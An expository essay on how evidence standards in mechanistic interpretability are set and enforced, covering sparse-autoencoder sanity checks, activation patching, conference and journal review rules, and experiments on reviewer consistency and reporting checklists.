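# Who enforces evidence standards in mechanistic interpretability

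## How interpretability findings are published and who can check them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer and predicts the next word. Engineers design the training procedure but don't write the computations the network learns, so researchers have to work them out from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

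An evidence standard is a shared expectation of what researchers must show before others accept a claim. Enforcing it means checking work against the standard and imposing consequences when the work falls short. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that has grown without widely enforced standards for auditing its experiments. The paper also proposes a reviewing platform to fill that gap, so readers should not rely on its description alone. Whether the description is right depends on who reads the findings and what power they have to enforce standards, which depends a good deal on where the findings are published.

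### What a claim looks like

A feature is a pattern in a neural network's internal activity that corresponds to some concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a single unit in a language model that represents the colour blue. The claim that the unit represents blue can be tested in three parts. The unit should be strongly active wherever the word "blue" occurs, it should stay near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activity should move the model's output towards or away from blue things. A researcher who has shown only that the unit responds to "blue" has found a correlation, and still needs to intervene on the unit to test whether it affects the output.

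Single units rarely behave so neatly. Many respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which they train to split the model's activity into a much larger number of features, with only a few active at a time. It approximates the activity x at some point in the model by a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

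Each d is one feature's direction, each z is that feature's strength, and for any given piece of text nearly all the z are zero. The training objective rewards only close reconstruction and sparseness. Researchers hope that features meeting those two goals will also match what the model computes, but the objective doesn't measure this. The dictionaries are large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Nobody reads that many by hand, so researchers commonly have another language model describe each feature and then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

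Researchers who report a circuit make a bigger claim, that a subset of the network's components carries out a particular behaviour. A common small example is continuing a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model tends to predict C. Barez and colleagues describe two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that produce this prediction together. One marks each position with the item that came just before it. The other finds the position marked B and copies the item there, which is C.

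To test whether a component matters, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, say "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The score for component k is a difference:

Δ(k) = F(second run with k patched) − F(second run as it was)

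Here F measures the model's preference for "Paris". A large Δ is evidence that k contributes, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends on how the experiment is set up. Lan and colleagues point out that measuring F in probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them can change how the important components rank, and that a poorly chosen second prompt can put the network into a state it would not normally reach. A reader who sees only the main result will not notice either problem.

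### Why such claims are easy to get wrong

The claim about blue could be false even if every number in the paper is correct.

More than one explanation may fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One of these networks computes exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) with two hidden layers of three units each. Many different circuits reproduced its output without error, and a given circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways. Two different algorithms both passed a standard causal test perfectly, each at more than one place in the network. These are toy networks, and the result does not show how many rival explanations a large model has. But nobody can list the rivals in a large model, so a researcher who stops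 after finding one good explanation has little idea what else would have passed. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may be too much to ask, and that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts behaviour or lets people control it. That seems reasonable, provided a paper offering such an explanation claims no more than that.

Reviewers cannot tell from the examples printed in a paper whether they are typical or were selected to fit the claim. The twenty passages on which a feature is most active may well all be about blue things, while thousands of weaker activations concern something else. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that reliance on intuition and individual examples had in some cases already caused illusory progress. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still list cherry-picking among the field's problems, along with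 missing baselines and under-reported reproducibility. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete slices of the data and reporting the failures.

An interpretability method can give readable output even on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers check for this with a null baseline, which means running the same analysis where there should be nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced such a test for methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision, by comparing their output on trained and untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and on copies of those models with random parameters. They then had another language model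 describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the real models, while a control that received pure noise as input scored near chance.

Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged but froze parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values, so that it could learn much less than usual. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent responses to human social situations.

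SAEs may still find real structure. Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, and the features from random networks were simpler and more often tied to a single word. A random network also preserves some of the structure in its input, which an SAE might be capturing quite accurately. But a high score alone doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computation. A reviewer can easily ask for the missing baseline, but somebody has to run it, and Korznikov and colleagues report that each SAE takes about twelve hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

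### Routes to publication

Findings reach readers by six main routes. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual venues differ.

| Route | Who reads the work before it appears | What that reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Main machine-learning conference (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR) | Usually three or more reviewers, and an area chair who weighs their reports | The anonymised paper and appendix, and code if the authors attach it |
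| Journal, such as Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) | An action editor and usually three reviewers | Much the same, with more room for revision |
| Non-archival workshop | Volunteer reviewers | A paper, often a short one, and perhaps code |
| Preprint on arXiv | Moderators, who look at subject and form and do not review the evidence | The manuscript |
| Research forum (LessWrong, the Alignment Forum) | Often nobody, though moderators screen newcomers | The post |
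| Developer's own website | Colleagues, and outsiders if the company invites them | Potentially everything, including unreleased models |

Conference and journal reviewers have the most obvious power because they can reject papers. They are usually unpaid, have several papers to review at once, and mostly judge experiments from the written description. Interpretability papers are also submitted to language processing conferences. For example, Lan and colleagues' call for auditing appeared in the main proceedings of ACL 2026.

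Workshop papers can be non-archival, which means that they don't count as formally published and may be submitted elsewhere. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) welcomed work at any stage and scheduled five weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. The previous edition drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno). Its organisers allowed submissions that were also under review at NeurIPS and sought reviewers who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). A workshop reviewer may well know the subject better than a conference reviewer does, but doesn't decide whether a non-archival paper is formally published.

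The Actionable Interpretability workshop (2025) hid authors and reviewers from each other and had no rebuttal phase for authors to answer criticism. So a reviewer who suspected a missing baseline had no formal way to request one and see the result before deciding. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, accepts both archival and non-archival papers and has a separate track for a reproducibility challenge.

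Researchers also get feedback on drafts outside these procedures. The acknowledgements of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early SAE paper, list seven researchers who commented on earlier versions. Such readers may be the best qualified a paper ever gets, but authors choose them and can ignore their feedback, and not every researcher knows enough suitable people to ask. Lan and colleagues similarly say that leading experts have internal checking that the broader community lacks.

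The routes also overlap. A finding can start as a forum post, become a preprint, go to a workshop and reach a conference a year later, and other researchers may build on it at any stage. To deal with this, Barez and colleagues colour their citations orange for books and peer-reviewed conference and journal papers, and green for everything else, including workshop papers, even though workshops have reviewers. They add that green work is not automatically worse, because some of it comes from leading organisations and may have had substantial internal review. That is fair, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular piece of work had such review.

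### What an enforcer needs

Enforcement, as used here, requires a stated rule, a competent checker with access to the code, data and model, and a consequence for breaking the rule.

An evidence standard has to be definite enough that authors know in advance what it requires and two checkers reach the same verdict. For example, it could require authors to report the same score for a copy of the model with random parameters, rather than just asking that features be "meaningful." Lan and colleagues suggest a guideline close to this one. Barez and colleagues propose a fuller protocol in which, for example, researchers who disable a circuit must also disable an equal number of random components and compare the damage. Neither group can require anyone to follow its recommendations.

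Someone competent to check the Eiffel Tower experiment would know to ask whether the result changes with a different metric or a different second prompt. Experienced practitioners may notice such issues informally, as Lan and colleagues say, but a reviewer from another part of machine learning may not know to look for them.

Who can check a finding depends on who has access to the model. Anyone with the original code and suitable hardware can repeat an experiment on Pythia, whose parameters are public. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activity inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, and the model then did no better than one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Checking that result directly requires GPT-4's parameters, which OpenAI had but outside reviewers did not.

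A venue can reject a paper or require revisions, and after publication the possible consequences are corrections and damaged reputations. In this field, rejection is a milder penalty than it sounds because the preprint stays available and people can keep citing it.

On these four conditions, a main conference looks strong on consequences and weak on access. Internal review at a developer is nearly the reverse, since the reviewers may know the subject and can inspect the model, but they work for the organisation that wants to publish. Forum readers may be expert and blunt, but they can withhold only their approval. These assessments are based on how each route is set up, and each could work better or worse in practice.

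Working out who enforces evidence standards takes several kinds of evidence. Written rules show what a venue asks for, but not whether anyone checks or follows them. Experiments on reviewing come closest to isolating cause and effect, though results from other fields may not apply to interpretability. A workshop's own figures describe real decisions about interpretability papers, but only at one venue. Case histories can show who corrected a mistaken claim and how long it took, but they leave out mistakes that nobody caught. Replications and code audits get nearer to how often claims hold up, although their results depend on how the auditors chose the papers. Researchers' own accounts are the best source on reputation and motive, with the usual weaknesses of self-report. Outsiders studying developers depend largely on what the companies choose to disclose. Trials of new reviewing arrangements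 can show whether people will do the extra work, but that doesn't establish whether the work makes findings more reliable.

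## What the written rules ask of authors and reviewers

Suppose an author submits a paper claiming that one SAE feature represents deception. Her evidence is twenty passages that strongly activate the feature. She picked the passages herself, and someone is lying in each one.

A sceptical reader would want four more things:

- a null baseline, here the same search on a copy of the model with random parameters
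- a causal test, in which she raises and lowers the feature and measures whether the model deceives more or less
- a held-out sample of text that played no part in finding or naming the feature, with plenty of honest passages in it
- confirmation by a second, independent method, such as a probe (a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activity, here to separate deceptive text from honest text)

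Nothing in the NeurIPS checklist, the ICML reviewer instructions, TMLR's acceptance criteria, or the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 2024 call and later notices to authors would require her to do any of these things. Several of the rules do give a reviewer good grounds to ask for them.

### Rules on disclosure

NeurIPS (2026) includes a checklist of 16 questions in the template that authors must use. They answer each question yes, no or N/A and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Half the questions concern the research itself: claims, limitations, proofs, reproducibility, code and data, experimental settings, statistical significance and computing resources. The other half deal mostly with ethics, licences, human participants and possible harms.

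The deception paper could answer all 16 questions honestly with only twenty passages as evidence. NeurIPS wants claims to match the results and reflect how far they should generalise, but its author answers that question herself. She can write under limitations that the passages are illustrative. She has to describe how she split her data, if she did, but she doesn't have to hold any back. She has no error bars because she has no measurements, and NeurIPS accepts a "no" with a proper justification.

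Two of the less obvious questions might be more useful to a reviewer. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for example on failed experiments that they left out. If an author dropped a causal test because it failed, a reviewer could suspect from an honest answer that something was missing, but couldn't tell what it was from a total in processor hours. Authors must also describe any language model that is an important part of their method. A reviewer should know if a language model came up with the label "deception", because Heap and colleagues found that such labels can score well on random networks too.

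NeurIPS is stricter about reproducibility. Every submission must offer some reasonable way to reproduce the results, though it doesn't have to include code. Reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. If the model is closed, other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results, so a developer that found its deception feature in an unreleased model would have to provide one. Reproduction is a weak test of this paper, though, because anyone who repeated the author's procedure exactly would get the same twenty passages and learn nothing about the thousands she left out.

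The checklist's origins help explain its emphasis. NeurIPS (2021) drew on an earlier reproducibility checklist for machine learning, documentation schemes for datasets and models, and other conferences' ethics questions. Authors who submit to language processing conferences will find much the same checklist, since ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* derives largely from the 2021 NeurIPS version.

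The workshop's organisers added a condition of their own in 2025. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), they told authors that papers "will be evaluated for reproducibility" and strongly encouraged them to share code, models and data. They did not explain there what would count as reproducible or whether reviewers would run anything. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) had listed only originality and novelty, technical strength and relevance as its criteria. The workshop's 2026 announcement does not mention reproducibility and refers authors to a separate call for details of scope and formatting.

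### Rules on whether the evidence supports the claim

ICML (2026) tells reviewers to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the empirical claims follow from the results. The deception paper does badly on this because its author chose passages in which somebody lies, and these would have looked the same whether the feature tracks deception, dialogue or crime fiction. A reviewer who follows the instruction carefully should notice this and can then ask for a held-out sample or a causal test.

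The rules are much less clear about what a reviewer should do if the author doesn't provide a causal test. ICML reviewers rate soundness from 1 to 4 and must justify a rating of fair or poor. They also give an overall score from 1 to 6. ICML describes a 4 (weak accept) as suiting a technically solid paper with some weaknesses, such as limited evaluation. Under these instructions, one reviewer could treat the missing causal test as limited evaluation and vote to accept, while another could conclude that the central claim has no support and vote to reject. Either could also report being "fairly confident" without having checked the details carefully, because ICML defines the middle of its confidence scale that way.

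The scales at NeurIPS are nearly the same, but its area chairs have a more useful power. NeurIPS has them write an initial assessment before authors respond, listing what would have to change for the paper to be accepted (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026). The handbook's examples of core issues include a missing critical baseline, so an area chair who knew the literature on random networks could make acceptance depend on the null baseline. But NeurIPS also tells area chairs to steer authors away from unreasonable requests for more experiments, and one who didn't know that literature might well consider the baseline unreasonable. Korznikov and colleagues' figure of about twelve hours per SAE suggests that one extra run is not unreasonable for most groups.

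TMLR has the clearest test. The most important question in its *Acceptance Criteria* is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. Reviewers answer yes or no, explain their answer, and mark each change they request as critical to acceptance or merely an improvement. A reviewer of the deception paper could answer no and mark the null baseline and the causal test as critical.

The author could instead reduce her claims, which TMLR accepts as a way to close a gap between claims and evidence. Without running new experiments, she could write that the feature is strongly active on twenty passages about lying, and that she has not tested what else activates it or what it does. This weaker claim might even be publishable, since TMLR tells reviewers who are unsure whether a finding is interesting to assume that it is. Letting authors reduce their claims seems sensible, because the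 weaker claim is true and readers can see what is missing. But other people could still cite the paper as the discovery of a deception feature.

An author who narrows a claim in this way is likely to get lower scores at ICML or NeurIPS. Reviewers there also rate significance and originality, and "we found a feature that is active on some passages about lying" will not score highly on either. ICML tells reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, but its definition of a full "accept" includes moderate-to-high impact. TMLR does not require novelty and avoids judging significance when it decides on acceptance, so its authors have less reason to inflate a claim.

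The workshop's organisers took a position closer to TMLR's. In 2025 they said they would not accept work that downplays or omits significant limitations, and that they welcomed inconclusive work whose authors were open about its weaknesses. The deception paper might be rejected as submitted if a reviewer recognised the missing tests as significant, but adding a paragraph that openly acknowledged them could be enough to fix this.

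The 2024 call comes closest to mentioning a causal test. Under topics for discussion, the organisers wrote that understanding what a component does requires principled techniques, ideally ones that intervene on the model, but they did not repeat this in their criteria for accepting papers. They also invited qualitative, exploratory analysis of a network's parts, which an author could reasonably take as an invitation to submit the twenty passages.

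### Who checks, and what follows from a breach

| Rule | Does it bind the author? | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS: include the checklist | Yes | Organisers | Desk rejection |
| NeurIPS: answer "yes" to its questions | No | Reviewers, if they use the checklist | Usually nothing, though a "no" on claims or reproducibility looks bad |
| NeurIPS: provide code | No, unless the contribution depends on it | Reviewers, if they open it | Usually nothing |
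| ICML: claims should follow from the experiments | Yes, but with no fixed threshold | Reviewers and area chair | A lower soundness rating, possibly rejection |
| TMLR: evidence must support the claims | Yes | At least three reviewers and an action editor, who decides | Revision or rejection |
| 2024 workshop: technical strength | Yes, but only as one criterion among several | Reviewers | Possibly rejection |
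| 2025 workshop: do not omit significant limitations | Yes | Volunteer reviewers | Rejection |
| 2025 workshop: reproducibility | The evaluation does, sharing code does not | Volunteer reviewers | Not stated |

The venues' firmest penalties are for violations that organisers can establish without judging the science. NeurIPS can desk-reject a paper for omitting the checklist, exceeding the length limit or failing to hide the authors' names. It can also desk-reject papers by grossly negligent reviewers. ICML reviewers who break their assigned policy on using language models risk desk rejection of their own submissions. ICML (2026) also tightened its rules against "thinly sliced contributions", where one author submits many small variations on a theme. It is harder to establish whether a feature represents deception, and no comparable penalty exists for getting that wrong.

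NeurIPS is also slightly inconsistent about how reviewers should use the checklist. It tells authors in the template that reviewers will be asked to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but it tells reviewers in the handbook that they should feel free to use it as a tool. Neither document assigns anyone to verify that a "yes" is true. Authors who answer yes must point to the relevant section of the paper, which makes checking easier for reviewers who want to do it.

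Appendices cause a similar problem. NeurIPS reviewers don't have to read them, and the 2024 workshop told authors not to expect reviewers to do so. NeurIPS warns authors against putting critical experiments in an appendix, yet its checklist instructions allow supporting evidence there. If the deception paper had a null baseline that came out badly, it could report the result in an appendix, where reviewers might not read it.

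In principle, NeurIPS can impose a much heavier sanction, because it reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication status for violating its code of ethics. The code says that submitted work should come with enough information to reproduce the results. But this appears in a list of proposed measures against harm, and it is hard to imagine an ordinary interpretability paper losing its publication status over it.

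TMLR's rules have more force after the decision. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a submission rejected after review stays public, along with its reviews. The editors-in-chief can also retract an accepted paper if its findings turn out to be wrong, even because of an honest mistake. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in. A reader who finds the deception preprint after a TMLR rejection can therefore look up why the reviewers were not convinced, but probably couldn't after a conference rejection.

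### No rule specific to interpretability

None of the rules above is specific to interpretability. The workshop's conditions come from people who work in the field, but any machine-learning workshop could adopt them unchanged.

The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines on contribution types set separate standards for general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results papers. Theory papers need sound proofs and appropriate assumptions, and reviewers should not penalise them for a lack of experiments. Use-inspired papers should address a real need from outside the NeurIPS community. Each set of standards is only a few paragraphs long, so a conference could write something similar for claims about what a network computes. For now, the deception paper would most likely be submitted as "general", where reviewers ask whether the paper supports its claims and uses appropriate methods.

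A finding qualifies as a negative result only if it runs counter to a popularly held understanding. Suppose another researcher finds that the deception feature appears just as readily in a random network. If most specialists already doubted the feature, reviewers might judge the refutation unsurprising and fail it on originality, even though the original claim was still circulating. The researcher could submit under "general" instead, but reviewers would still rate the paper's originality.

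The field has no shared standard that a venue could adopt. Barez and colleagues describe its standards as still evolving and cite several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. They discuss the limitations of their own protocol, which combines five dimensions of evaluation, and count evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems. In 2024 the workshop's organisers asked which metrics the field should use to validate its interpretations. Two years later there are more candidate answers, but none of the venues' rules mentions any of them.

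### Whether fixed rules would help

The main argument against fixed rules is that the field is too young for them. A test that looks rigorous now may turn out to be flawed, and a venue that had made it compulsory would be slow to drop it. In Méloux and colleagues' toy network, for example, rival explanations passed the same causal test. Researchers also want different things from an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including a pragmatic one that aims at useful safety interventions and an ambitious one that aims at complete understanding. A monitor that flags deceptive text may need little more than good accuracy on new text, but a claim to have found how the model deceives needs at least a causal test, so a single list of compulsory experiments would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

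The other worry is that readers may take a completed checklist as a sign that the work is sound, when authors can complete one without doing the work well. Suppose a venue required "a null baseline" without specifying which kind. In Heap and colleagues' tests, pure noise was often a much easier control to beat than a random copy of the model, so the deception paper's author could compare her feature with noise, report a large gap and meet the requirement.

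The usual reply is that rules can be minimal. A venue could require authors to report a result without requiring any particular outcome, and let them explain why a test doesn't apply. The NeurIPS format of an answer plus a justification already works this way. For instance, a rule could require anyone who claims that a feature represents a concept to report how often the feature is active on a random sample of text and what the same analysis gives on a randomised copy of the model, or to explain why they haven't. A researcher with a new method could still comply. Authors could still choose a bad baseline, but reviewers could see the choice and criticise it. Lan and colleagues would have the community write and revise such guidelines, which might also help with outdated tests.

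This reply seems right for some of the four tests but not others. Testing on a held-out sample takes little work, and nearly every claim about what a feature represents implies a prediction about new text, so omitting this test is hard to justify. The null baseline takes more work, including care in choosing the control. Whether a causal test is required should depend on the wording of the claim, since an author who says only that a feature is correlated with deception doesn't need one. Confirmation by a second method would be the hardest to write into a rule. If a probe and an SAE both detect the word "lie", their results will agree, and a venue would have to define independence well enough to exclude such cases.

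## Experiments on peer review, checklists and preprints

At most venues, a few reviewers decide whether a paper's evidence is good enough. Whether the deception paper has to include a null baseline depends on whether its reviewers think to ask for one. Researchers have tested parts of this process by sending the same papers to two committees, asking randomly chosen authors to complete a checklist, and giving reviewers feedback on their reviews.

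None of these studies was limited to interpretability papers. The findings on committees should still apply fairly well, because the studies took place at conferences that publish interpretability research. The best evidence on checklists applies less well, because it comes from animal research, where people already agree on the main safeguards against bias.

### Whether two committees agree

NeurIPS 2014 programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. They revisited the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs ran a larger version, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked papers at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split those reviewers at random between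 two copies of the paper. The committees did not know about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before they received two sets of reviews, and had to answer each set separately.

| | Both committees accepted | Only one accepted | Neither accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 22 | 43 | 101 | 166 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 99 | 203 | 580 | 882 |

The 580 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

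The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, which sounds respectable, but most of that agreement was about papers to reject. An author whose paper got in may care more about how many of one committee's accepted papers the other would have turned down. Suppose each committee accepts a share a of the papers, and exactly one committee accepts a share d. Since the committees accept equally many papers, half of the disagreements are papers that only the first one accepts. These make up d/2 of all papers, so as a share of the first committee's accepted papers they are

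(d/2) / a = d / (2a)

In 2021 the committees gave 401 acceptances in 1,764 decisions, so a was 0.2273, and d was 203/882, or 0.2302:

0.2302 / (2 × 0.2273) = 0.506

About half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The share was 51.9% for the committee that accepted 206 papers and 49.2% for the one that accepted 195. The figure for 2014 was 49.4%.

Two committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate, a, would disagree on 2a(1 − a) of the papers, or 35.1%, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. Real committees disagree much less often, but they are still far from consistent. The share of accepted papers that would change, about half here, also depends on how selective the conference is. With the same 23% disagreement and an acceptance rate of one half, only 23% of accepted papers would change. When Beygelzimer and colleagues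 counted only papers that one committee had chosen for a talk or a spotlight, the other committee disagreed on 89% of them.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers rather than evidence. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed, and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if a weak acceptance and a near-miss rejection count as agreement.

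The more worrying cases for evidence standards are those in which one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw, and the other did not. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Six papers out of 203 is not many, but nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed.

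The experiment doesn't show how likely a reviewer is to notice a missing control, which would be the most useful number for interpretability. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing that the deception paper lacks a null baseline. All three would miss it with probability 0.7³, or 34%. With two such committees, one would notice and the other wouldn't in about 45% of cases (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). If each committee had a specialist who always noticed, both would catch it. The 30% is invented, but this rough calculation suggests that choosing reviewers who know the subject could do more to enforce this standard than adding a fourth reviewer who doesn't.

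The closest data on whether reviewers reliably notice problems come from ethics flags. In 2021, reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Among the papers reviewed by two sets of committees, one set flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Reviewers may well be better at noticing a missing baseline, which is closer to their expertise, but it would be rash to assume that they reliably do so without a prompt.

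#### Shared opinion and correctness

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score depends on the paper and how much on the reviewer. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as a sum:

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous this reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After correcting for generosity, individual opinion accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

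The term f, which Cortes and Lawrence call the paper's objective quality, captures only what the reviewers have in common. If none of the deception paper's reviewers knows that random networks can yield readable features, they may all give it a high score, and their shared mistake will raise f. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would be consistent and still wrong.

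They also compared review scores with later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was essentially zero (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging, since enforcement mostly requires keeping out weak papers. But citations measure influence, and a paper with an unsupported claim about a deception feature could easily be cited often.

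Author responses and discussion did little to bring the two committees closer. In 2021 the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before these stages and 0.586 afterwards. Reviewers on the same committee may still persuade each other. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites a measurement at ICLR in which disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by roughly 9 to 10% after authors responded. If both findings hold generally, discussion makes a committee look more certain without making a second committee much more likely to reach the same verdict.

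Huang's own work concerns ICLR, which publishes a good deal of interpretability research. He fitted a statistical model to the public scores of about 36,000 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025, then used it to simulate pairs of committees. He estimated that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers. This is probably too low, since the model gave 21.9% with four reviewers per committee, while the 2021 NeurIPS experiment found 26.6% (excluding withdrawn papers). Huang found no robust sign that decisions had become less stable, even though submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher and relies on a model rather than an experiment, so it adds only a little to the NeurIPS results. It does make it less likely that those results were peculiar to NeurIPS.

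Some of the disagreement measured in the 2021 experiment could come from authors giving up on one committee. Some authors put more effort into answering the more favourable set of reviews, and in 50 cases they answered only that set. This may be why duplicated papers had an average acceptance rate of 22.7%, against 25.8% for the rest.

Inconsistent reviewing also weakens rejection as a penalty. In 2021, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other had rejected, with the manuscripts unchanged. The chance would be higher for a borderline paper. An author whose reviewers ask for an inconvenient causal test can run it, or submit the same paper to the next conference and hope that the reviewers there don't ask for it.

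### Whether checklists change papers or only forms

A checklist can lead authors to fill in the form, describe their work more fully in the paper, or do different experiments. Only the last adds evidence, although fuller description helps readers see what is missing.

The cleanest test comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, including how many animals the researchers used and how they allocated them to groups. Many journals had endorsed the guidelines, but reporting had not improved much. For *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) worked with *PLOS ONE*, which randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts to normal handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. Authors in the checklist group had to give the page where they addressed each item,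 but nobody at the journal compared their answers with the manuscript.

Trained assessors, who did not know each paper's group, then scored the 672 accepted papers on 38 items. No paper in either group met all of them. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one item improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept (food, lighting, temperature and so on), which was met by 52.1% of papers in the control group and 74.1% in the checklist group.

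An author can fix that item by adding a sentence. Blinding means that the person measuring the outcome doesn't know which animals had the treatment, so an author can't add it at submission, when the animals have already been measured. Papers reported blinded assessment about equally often with and without the checklist (19.2% and 18.8%). More papers reported random allocation in the checklist group (41.5% against 29.1%), but Hair and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. Their main analysis also corrected strictly for the number of comparisons, so they may have missed modest improvements.

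Interpretability researchers can add experiments after submission more easily than biologists can. A null baseline for the deception paper could use the same model and mostly the same code, whereas a biologist would need new animals. Korznikov and colleagues' twelve hours per SAE would fit easily into most author response periods. So a checklist that arrives late could still change the experiments in an interpretability paper, if somebody insists on it.

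The *PLOS ONE* trial also shows how much the wording of an item matters. Assessors who had passed a training course agreed almost perfectly on whether a title named the species, but no better than chance on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. A rule requiring an SAE feature to be "adequately validated" would probably produce similarly poor agreement.

#### Editors who check

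Nature's journals took a stricter approach from May 2013, requiring life-science authors to complete a checklist when revising their papers. Editors worked with authors to complete it. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, along with papers on similar topics in other journals. Assessors checked whether each paper addressed four safeguards: random allocation, blinding, sample-size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis.

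Among the Nature journals' papers on animal experiments, the number that addressed all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, it went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189. The Nature journals fell well short of the researchers' 80% target, but the change was much larger than the one the ARRIVE request produced.

A paper could meet the requirement by stating that its authors had not used a safeguard. The figures separate the papers that described using one from those that merely addressed it:

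| Safeguard | Papers that described using it, before and after | Of the remaining papers, those that addressed it at all, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | 4.0% → 22.8% | 1.6% → 55.3% |
| Sample size calculation | 2.0% → 14.8% | 1.6% → 58.4% |
| Method of random allocation | 1.8% → 11.2% | 8.3% → 64.2% |

Most of the improvement is in the right-hand column. For example, many more authors wrote that nobody had been blinded. The left-hand column rose as well, although the change for random allocation was not quite significant after correction. Part of that rise may also reflect better reporting, since some authors may have blinded their assessors all along and only started to mention it. The people scoring the papers had only the text to go on, so they could not distinguish new blinding from newly reported blinding. The researchers describe the improvements in experimental design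 as "much more modest" than those in reporting.

A similar rule for interpretability would probably lead many authors to write "we did not run a null baseline". This would be useful because readers who saw that sentence in the deception paper would know not to rely on the paper too much, and reviewers would find the gap harder to overlook. People could also count the missing baselines. But it would be a mistake to report the compliance rate as a rise in the quality of evidence.

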